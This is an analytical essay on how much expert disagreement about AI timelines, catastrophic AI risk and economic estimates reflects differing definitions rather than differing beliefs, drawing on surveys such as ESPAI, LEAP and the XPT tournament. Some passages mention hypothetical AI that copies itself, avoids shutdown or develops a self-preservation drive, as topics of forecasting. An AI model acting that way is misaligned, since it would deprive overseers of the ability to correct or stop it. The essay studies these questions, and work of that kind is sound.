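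Suppose forecasts of next year's growth have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so disagreement, measured as a variance, is 0.3² = 0.09. In a calm period, shared shocks might have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Uncertainty is then 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In a turbulent period, shared shocks might have a standard deviation of 2 points. Uncertainty then rises to 0.09 + 4 = 4.09, or a standard deviation of about 2 points, even though disagreement is unchanged.

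Disagreement tracks uncertainty well only while the risk of shared shocks stays about the same. It is also a poorer guide over longer horizons, because they leave more time for such shocks to accumulate. Lahiri and Sheng found support for both points in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants give probabilities as well as best estimates.

Later work gives less support for using disagreement to measure uncertainty. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2021), Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy studied individual answers to the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They found that the link between disagreement and uncertainty was too weak to matter economically, in both calm and volatile conditions. If they are right, disagreement is not a good substitute for asking forecasters how sure they are, even in stable periods.

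Forecasters of GDP growth eventually find out when they have all been wrong, but nobody can directly check estimates of a construct such as the fiscal multiplier, so a shared mistake can last much longer. In a meta-analysis, Ismayilov combined more than 3,200 estimates from 131 studies and found an average multiplier of 0.75 to 0.83, close to the 0.85 in Gechert's meta-analysis. But the two analyses draw on much the same kind of research, and Gechert warns that nobody knows whether that research as a whole is unbiased. Ismayilov found signs that researchers had published some results selectively, which would bias any simple average.

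Orphanides and van Norden found that eight methods of estimating the output gap mostly moved up and down together from quarter to quarter. An economist who saw all eight estimates rise in the same quarter might reasonably have felt more confident in them. But every method had to estimate the current trend without data from later quarters, and those data led to large revisions in all eight.

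## Forecasts of human-level AI: how much of the spread comes from the definition

Economists can often convert one kind of estimate into another, such as a gain in TFP into a gain in labor productivity. This is rarely possible with forecasts of human-level AI, because nobody knows how many years separate the events that different definitions describe. ESPAI's questions about tasks and occupations are a partial exception. As defined, the two events should happen at nearly the same time, so the 70 years between the forecasts are hard to interpret as a real interval.

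### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided" machines can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both definitions, respondents were asked to consider "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

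An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks. A surgeon diagnoses, operates and supervises trainees, and deciding which of these to do next is also a task. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply could therefore do the surgeon's whole job. Full automation of labor (FAOL) could even come before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living. Machines would also be better than engineers at combining separate machines into one that can do a whole job, so there is little reason to allow a few extra years for engineers to do it.

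In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50% in each round:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at 10% probability than at 50%. In 2023 the forecast for HLMI reached 10% by 2027 and the one for FAOL by 2037. The FAOL forecast then took another 79 years to reach 50%, rising about half a percentage point a year. When a forecast rises that slowly, a modest change in probability shifts the date by many years, which helps explain how the 50% date for FAOL could move 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%, the FAOL forecast is between 10% and 50%. The two groups therefore differed by less than 40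 percentage points about that year, although their 50% dates were 69 years apart.

### What could produce the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Because they assigned the questions at random, they can rule out that more cautious researchers happened to get the FAOL question. They also split respondents evenly between fixed years and fixed probabilities, so the date formats cannot explain much of the gap either. Respondents given fixed years were mistakenly asked about a longest period of 40 years for HLMI but 50 for other milestones, and the team kept this mistake so that the rounds would stay comparable. It could have affected only that half of the answers.

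The other explanations are harder to dismiss. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or bans on AI, though the allowance would have to be large. If HLMI were 80% likely by 2116 without disruption, respondents would have to see a 38% chance of a disruption that prevents it to lower their estimate to 50%.

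The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace nursery teachers, for example, until 2100 can hardly put FAOL in 2047. Respondents who got the HLMI question weren't asked about occupations first, and may not have thought of any hard cases.

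Respondents may also not have seen the two events as closely connected, or may have ignored the instruction about adoption when they thought about jobs. Grace and colleagues changed the definition, the instruction and the preceding questions together, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed. If they had asked some respondents about specific occupations before asking about HLMI, they could have measured the effect of order separately.

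A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This doesn't prove that the FAOL date is the mistaken one, since reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all areas. But the calculation ignored any acceleration, and 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had sped up.

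### How much of the spread the two questions explain

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the choice of question matters. Suppose the average probability for 2047 was 50% among people asked about HLMI and 20% among people asked about FAOL. About 69% of the answers concerned HLMI and 31% FAOL, so the variance between the two questions is

0.69 × 0.31 × 0.30² ≈ 0.019

In Adamczewski's pooled data for 2048, the middle half of the answers ran from about 1% to 60%, which would fit a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, or a variance of 0.09. The choice of question would then explain about 21% of the variance. Even a 40-point difference between the questions, which is too large to fit the published figures, would explain only 38%. These shares include the effects of the instruction and the preceding questions, so the definition itself probably explains less.

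Most of the spread is therefore among people who answered the same question. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave earlier dates in all three rounds.

Another group gave much earlier dates under the same definition. The AI Digest used ESPAI's wording for HLMI in its 2025 forecasting survey. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers, half of the 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Most of them found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also answered more than a year after the ESPAI respondents. Self-selection and recent progress could both have brought the dates forward, since the definition was the same.

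### An easier milestone with a later date

LEAP asked a newer version of the question in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI in two ways. The main text gives detailed criteria and presents the forecasts as based on them, while a footnote gives a shorter definition.

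| Milestone | Human standard to beat | How much work | Physical work | Cost limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Included | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people |
| LEAP's AGI, main text | 90th percentile of professionals in 2025 | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Up to 5 times the cost of people |
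| LEAP's AGI, footnote | Top human performance | The "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks | Excluded | None stated |

Neither of LEAP's definitions is stricter than the other in every respect. An AI that beat 95% of lawyers, accountants and programmers at nearly everything they do, but not the very best ones, would meet only the main definition. An AI that surpassed the best people at most office work, but cost 20 times their salary, would meet only the definition in the footnote.

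The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The condition is easy to overlook, and the announcement's heading leaves it out. A forecaster who held all the median views would put the chance of AGI at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, reaching an even chance in about 2057.

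LEAP's date is ten years later than ESPAI's date for HLMI, even though LEAP's milestone should be easier to reach. It leaves out physical work, allows a tenth of the tasks to remain beyond AI, and lets AI cost five times as much as people. The 2023 researchers also answered before more than two years of rapid progress, which should have made LEAP's date earlier still. Since the differences in definition should also make LEAP's date earlier, something else must explain the gap, such as who answered or how each survey combined the answers.

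Part of the delay could come from the vote. LEAP asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and they might not agree until years after it does. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by ten years of argument about whether it exists, should answer 2055.

### Whether AGI already exists

Two people can agree about everything current AI systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. AGI exists if "general" means able to do competent work on almost any subject people write about, but not if AGI means HLMI, because nobody has built machines that can replace electricians and surgeons.

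Other definitions use economic effects instead of capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists two such definitions, $100 billion in profits and world GDP growth of 10%. By either one, AGI had not arrived at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.4 billion then, according to Epoch AI, so none could have been making $100 billion in profit. A system could also meet an economic definition but not one based on capabilities, or the reverse. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that only targets advertisements, and a fully general system could have little effect on growth if governments banned most uses of it.

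*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead measures AI against human cognition. It argues that the lack of a concrete definition hides how far current AI remains from human-level thinking. A measurable standard would let people check whether a system meets it, but they could still disagree about whether to call such a system AGI, much as psychologists disagree about what intelligence tests measure.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, uses yet another criterion, independence, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived, because a talented mathematician had to guide the AI for months. The definition of HLMI also requires independence, with the word "unaided". Someone who cares only about what people and AI can achieve together could accept his whole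 account of the proof and still conclude that AGI has arrived.

### A forecast that events have overtaken

Some milestones leave much less room for argument about their definition. In 2025 LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

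ESPAI's respondents had also expected a long wait. In 2023 they predicted that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind 20 years after writing a bestselling novel, which puts the solution in the 2040s at the earliest.

Three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours. OpenAI had given the system all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems and did not expect it to solve any.

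On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He said he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026).

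The checks on this proof show how precisely a target can be defined. Alpöge wrote it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Several independent programs had confirmed its reasoning. The communities also used two tools to check its conclusion against a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. A valid proof of a slightly different theorem would have failed that test. Surveys about AGI have no equivalent, since nobody has written a version of "AGI exists" that a program could compare with the world.

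Even Marcus, who stresses how much Alpöge contributed, says that Alpöge and the AI solved the problem jointly. The experts who gave 81% and those who gave 30% now have little reason to dispute whether AI has at least helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Their earlier disagreement must have been largely about the facts, such as how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. If people still argued over whether the event had happened, as they do with AGI, that would suggest they had been forecasting partly different things.

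This check can miss differences in how people understood the threshold when an event goes far beyond it, because they may all agree that the event happened. LEAP's rules count help from AI as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists find the AI's part "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If AI had supplied only one useful step in a human proof, experts would have disagreed about whether it counted. An expert who gave 30% may have imagined a stricter test than one who gave 81%, but the actual achievement was large enough that it would have passed both tests.

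LEAP will count a solution only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found one. If there are none by the first deadline, at the end of 2027, the answer for that date is no, even if every mathematician accepts the proofs. Careful forecasters therefore had to predict how fast the institute would act as well as how fast AI would improve.

LEAP's other questions suggest that experts disagree widely even when organizers define the quantity in detail. For example, a quarter of the experts expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect less than 10%. Across all the questions where forecasters could state a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variance to disagreement and 49% to individual uncertainty. The organizers dropped one question, about AI tutoring in schools,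 because forecasters had read it in opposing ways despite extensive vetting. Less obvious misunderstandings may have gone unnoticed in other questions.

### Forecasters who agree about next year

If people disagree about when HLMI will arrive because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, short-term results should favour one side. The AI Digest survey provides a test, because its participants also predicted AI's scores on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

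| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. One plausible reason for the similar accuracy is that the median forecast was too high for one benchmark and too low for two others, so optimism about AI progress helped on some questions and hurt on others.

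Epoch AI suggests that people with longer timelines may expect similar benchmark scores but think the scores are weaker evidence of progress towards HLMI. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. This would be a disagreement about validity. Higher scores on the same benchmark wouldn't settle it, because even if an AI solved every problem in a software benchmark, one person might conclude that it could nearly replace programmers, and another that the benchmark left out most of what programmers do.

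The survey also asked about AI companies' revenue. The median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Some forecasters may have confused annualized revenue, which projects the current rate over a year, with the total for 2025. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly meant the annualized figure, two clearly meant the total, and the rest were vague. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating how fast revenue would grow.

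The comparison between short and long timelines covers only one year, and the timelines in its "long" group were not very long, since nine-tenths of all participants expected HLMI by 2040. LEAP's 2026 survey included a broader range of people. It asked about a METR benchmark that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, in hours of expert human work. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the median was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

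These three groups agreed about the next eight months, but their longer-term forecasts for the same benchmark differed by up to nine years. Disagreement about how benchmarks relate to HLMI cannot explain that gap, because the question was not about HLMI. The groups seem to disagree about how long rapid progress will last, which has little effect on forecasts for the same year.

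## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI: what the percentages refer to

Forecasts of HLMI come with a definition of HLMI, but estimates of the danger from AI, nicknamed p(doom), often circulate as percentages with no definition of the event. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* opens with two extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Those two surely disagree, but two people who say 2% and 12% may just be talking about different events.

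The percentage may be the probability of human extinction, of a loss of control over AI, of permanent disempowerment (people survive but no longer decide their own future), or of any very bad outcome. It may cover this century or all future time, and it may or may not assume that someone builds advanced AI. The policy brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives two typical versions of the question. One is about the probability of an apocalypse caused by AI, with no date, and the other is about the odds of a major AI catastrophe in the next five years.

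### Four numbers from one person

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will exist by 2100, and that AI cannot cause a disaster until it is advanced. If it exists by then, she thinks there is a 4% chance it will have wiped out humanity by 2100, and a further 8% chance it will have permanently disempowered people without killing them all. She adds 4 percentage points for extinction or disempowerment after 2100, and 10 points for other terrible outcomes at any time, such as a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

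| Event | Her answer |
| --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.5 × 4% = 2% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 0.5 × 12% = 6% |
| The same, assuming that advanced AI exists by 2100 | 12% |
| AI ever causes any extremely bad outcome | 6% + 4% + 10% = 20% |

Her highest answer is ten times her lowest, though her views have not changed. She would give another number if asked about AI taking control, since she might think that AI could take over and still treat people well.

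Forecasters' answers depend on which outcome they are asked about and what they are told to assume. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 but a 0.38% chance of extinction. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters also more than quadrupled their extinction estimates when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence or "transformative" AI would arrive by 2070. Someone who quotes the higher estimate without that assumption therefore makes their forecast look more than four times as high as it was.

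### Four questions with nearly the same answer

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about future AI advances causing this outcome, the second about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, and the third about future AI advances causing it within 100 years.

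All of the survey's respondents received a separate question about good and bad outcomes for humanity, with instructions to assume that HLMI will exist. The worst of the five options was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
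| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The similar medians could reflect a robust belief. Respondents who expect HLMI within a few decades may think most of the danger will come in the next 100 years, so the time limit excludes little of it. They may also think that AI would cause extinction mainly by escaping human control, so the first two questions describe nearly the same event. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that answers to the narrower questions set a minimum for the general one. For example, anyone who sees a 5% chance over the next century should see at least a 5% chance with no time limit.

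The other reading is that respondents mostly ignored the details, and wrote 5% beside any disaster that seemed unlikely but worth worrying about.

Answers to the second question support this reading. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Another is terrorists using AI to design a virus, and 73% of the respondents who rated such scenarios thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. A consistent person therefore cannot give a higher probability to the second question than to the first. Yet the group asked the second question gave higher answers, and in 2022 the medians were also 10% for the second question and 5% for the first. The difference between the 2023 means is 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a loss of control may have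 brought to mind a vivid scenario that the general question did not.

The doubling of the median makes this effect look larger than it was. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% under the first question to 51% under the second, but that was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

The answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes are also hard to reconcile with careful reading. The question covers more kinds of disaster than the others and assumes that HLMI exists, which should usually raise the estimate. But its mean was the lowest of the four, even though the same people had also answered one of the other questions. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their answers. Some may also have thought that permanent disempowerment need not be extremely bad if the machines in charge looked after people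 well.

The time limit lowered the mean by about two points, as it should have. Respondents therefore paid some attention to the wording, but their answers changed only weakly and sometimes in the wrong direction. The survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of a disaster seriously, but poor evidence of how much more likely they consider one kind of disaster than another.

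### What the respondents imagined

Because the four sets of answers were close, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind may have been extinction or similar disempowerment. This follows only if respondents distinguished between the wordings, and their answers give some reason to doubt that they did.

Grace is more cautious in the AI Impacts FAQ. She says one of the survey's main weaknesses is that it is not entirely clear which outcomes the experts imagine, or how much of their probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low. Some respondents wrote in other risks when they had the chance, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about problems other than extinction.

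The survey team included disempowerment to cover every future that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive. The distinction between extinction and disempowerment may not matter much to a government deciding whether to take AI risk seriously. But Grace warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if "extinction" makes people think of different causes. A reader might picture a virus that kills everyone, when the respondent was thinking of people gradually handing every important decision to machines.

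### Months of argument in 2022

The XPT defined its events more strictly than ESPAI did. According to a summary by the institute and Hadshar, it counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a catastrophe only if more than 10% of humanity died within five years. A future in which eight billion people lived under AI rule would count as neither. ESPAI's 5% and the XPT's estimates therefore refer to different events, although commentators often put them side by side.

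The tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
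| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

It also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This is evidence against the idea that the disagreement came from different definitions of an AI disaster, because those definitions wouldn't affect a forecast about nuclear war. Some people may think the world is more fragile than others do. Or some may be more willing to give large percentages, in which case the correlation reflects how they use the scale.

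In their article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest why the forecasts did not converge. Ideal reasoners who shared their evidence should have moved closer together, but the participants may have looked for support for what they already thought, which is easier when forecasts can't be checked for decades. As evidence, the article reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The first finding could also have an innocent explanation, because anyone who expects the danger to arrive late will make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

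Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One said he had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. Another wanted live calls because written comment threads were a poor way to discuss complicated questions. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups also came from different circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. It is therefore unclear from the tournament whether better conversations would have brought the two sides together.

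Accuracy on near-term questions has not settled whether superforecasters or experts were right about catastrophic risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

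### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute then tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

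Both sides forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Matthews (2024) gives the definition in Vox as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or world GDP below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

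The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides expect different answers. If both sides gave "yes" a 30% chance, the gap would on average stay the same size, because each side's present estimate is already an average of what it would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the chance of each.

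One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer should close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants, or roughly 5%. Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years, were weak cruxes. Several cruxes together might explain more than 5% of the gap, but the institute did not know how strongly their answers were related, so it could not add up their effects.

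The two sides agreed about more when they looked further ahead. The sceptics put the chance of AI surpassing people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. They also gave similar answers about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included extinction, a large fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. These estimates differed by a factor of 1.3, compared with more than 160 for the narrower event over the shorter period.

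The sceptics' 30% covers a longer period (1,000 years) and many more outcomes than the worried group's 20%, so the higher figure doesn't show that the sceptics were more afraid of AI.

The two sides disagreed most about the catastrophe with exact thresholds and less about a looser collection of outcomes. This also counts against the idea that a vague definition caused the original gap, since a more precise definition should then have brought them closer. Their forecasts of when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future help to explain the pattern. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI eventually, but thought the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, and expected a more intelligent successor to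 be similarly dangerous. Because the period and the outcomes were changed together, the study cannot show how much each contributed to the agreement.

Misunderstanding is also a weaker explanation here than in an ordinary survey, because the institute judged that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. One reader of the post disputed this, noting that the sceptics' version of the worried group's summary left out its opening point, that survival requires many things to go right. Even so, people who had spent weeks on one agreed definition gave estimates more than a hundred times apart. Most of that disagreement must have been about the world, including what counts as good evidence, since the sceptics gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

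### A different kind of number

Lohn thinks some of the disagreement may come from differences in what people mean by a probability. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She knows that at least one of the six sides has a star, and that at most four do, if all three hidden sides have one. If she assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. Asked how likely a star is, she could defend 17%, 33% or 67%, depending on whether she took the question to be about certainty, likelihood or plausibility.

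For AI, Lohn proposes splitting an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The stated probability is then

p = C / (C + N)

He applies this to the collaboration's starting estimates. The sceptics could have had C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The worried group could have had the same C with N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998, which gives 25%. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

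Even if this is so, the two groups would still disagree widely about the facts, not just about words, because in the example the sceptics have over 300 times as much evidence against a catastrophe as the worried group. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that they also differed about the evidence for one. He recommends asking experts two further questions: how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen, and how certain they are that it will not. Nobody had asked the participants either question.

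His brief also changes what the 25% refers to. It introduces the figure as the probability of an existential catastrophe and later calls it the probability of extinction, although the forecasters had also counted a collapse with survivors.

### Tools and agents

Field's survey may help explain such differences in outlook. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and how familiar they were with certain technical terms.

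*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution.

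The first group knew less about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who know the argument can explain how a system with a harmless goal could become dangerous. But the survey cannot show that learning the argument made anyone worried, since they may have been worried before they learned it.

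The sample is also small and uneven. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. About nine in ten of those he invited didn't answer, and the people who did may have had stronger opinions. The clusters are patterns of correlation between answers, so many respondents may hold a mix of both views.

Some of the statements were also open to interpretation. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both, at least 20% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of different exaggerations, since the statement does not specify who overstates the risks or by how much.

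Two researchers asked about AI causing extinction may therefore picture very different machines, one a program that waits for instructions and the other something closer to a rival species. A more exact definition of extinction would not bring their answers together, because they disagree partly about what future AI systems will be like. Evidence might bring them closer. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates.

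## What an average of conflicting estimates means

Someone who has to act on conflicting estimates usually wants a single number. There are many ways to calculate one, and they can give very different results from the same estimates. The right method depends on why the experts disagree.

A survey about the social discount rate shows how much the choice can matter. This rate is the percentage by which a government reduces the value of future costs and benefits for each year until they arrive. A pound that arrives in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%.

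### Two readings of one survey

Weitzman emailed economists to ask what real interest rate governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. The answers from 2,160 economists used in *Gamma Discounting* (2001) ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4%.

Weitzman did not average the rates themselves. He turned each one into a discount factor, which is the present value of one dollar that arrives in H years, and averaged the factors. If expert i gives the rate rᵢ, the combined rate R(H) is the one that satisfies

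exp(−H × R(H)) = average of exp(−H × rᵢ)

Suppose two experts recommend discount rates of 1% and 7%. Over 100 years, their discount factors are exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and exp(−7) ≈ 0.001. The average is about 0.184, nearly all of which comes from the 1% estimate. That average corresponds to a rate of 1.69%.

The combined discount rate falls as the horizon grows, from 4.0% for one year to 2.8% for 30 years and 1.2% for 400 years. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that people with a high discount rate care very little about the distant future, so their opinions hardly count there, and the opinions of patient people determine the rate in the very long run.

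Freeman and Groom (2015), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that economists could have read Weitzman's question in two ways. The words "interest rate" suggest he wanted a forecast of what safe investments will earn, but the mention of climate change suggests he was asking an ethical question about how much people today owe later generations.

If the answers express ethical views, asking more economists measures their disagreement more accurately but doesn't reduce it. Freeman and Groom think Weitzman's method is defensible in that case, though contentious. Other methods are defensible too, such as a majority vote, which would probably select the median answer of 3% for every horizon.

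If the answers are forecasts of one true rate, they contain errors, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With enough experts, answers split evenly between 1% and 7% could establish that the true rate is 4%. The discount factor for 100 years would then be exp(−4) ≈ 0.018, about a tenth of 0.184, the average of the discount factors at 1% and 7%.

Two experts are not enough for this. Freeman and Groom give a formula for n experts who are independent, equally reliable and right on average:

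R(H) = r̄ − σ²H / 2n

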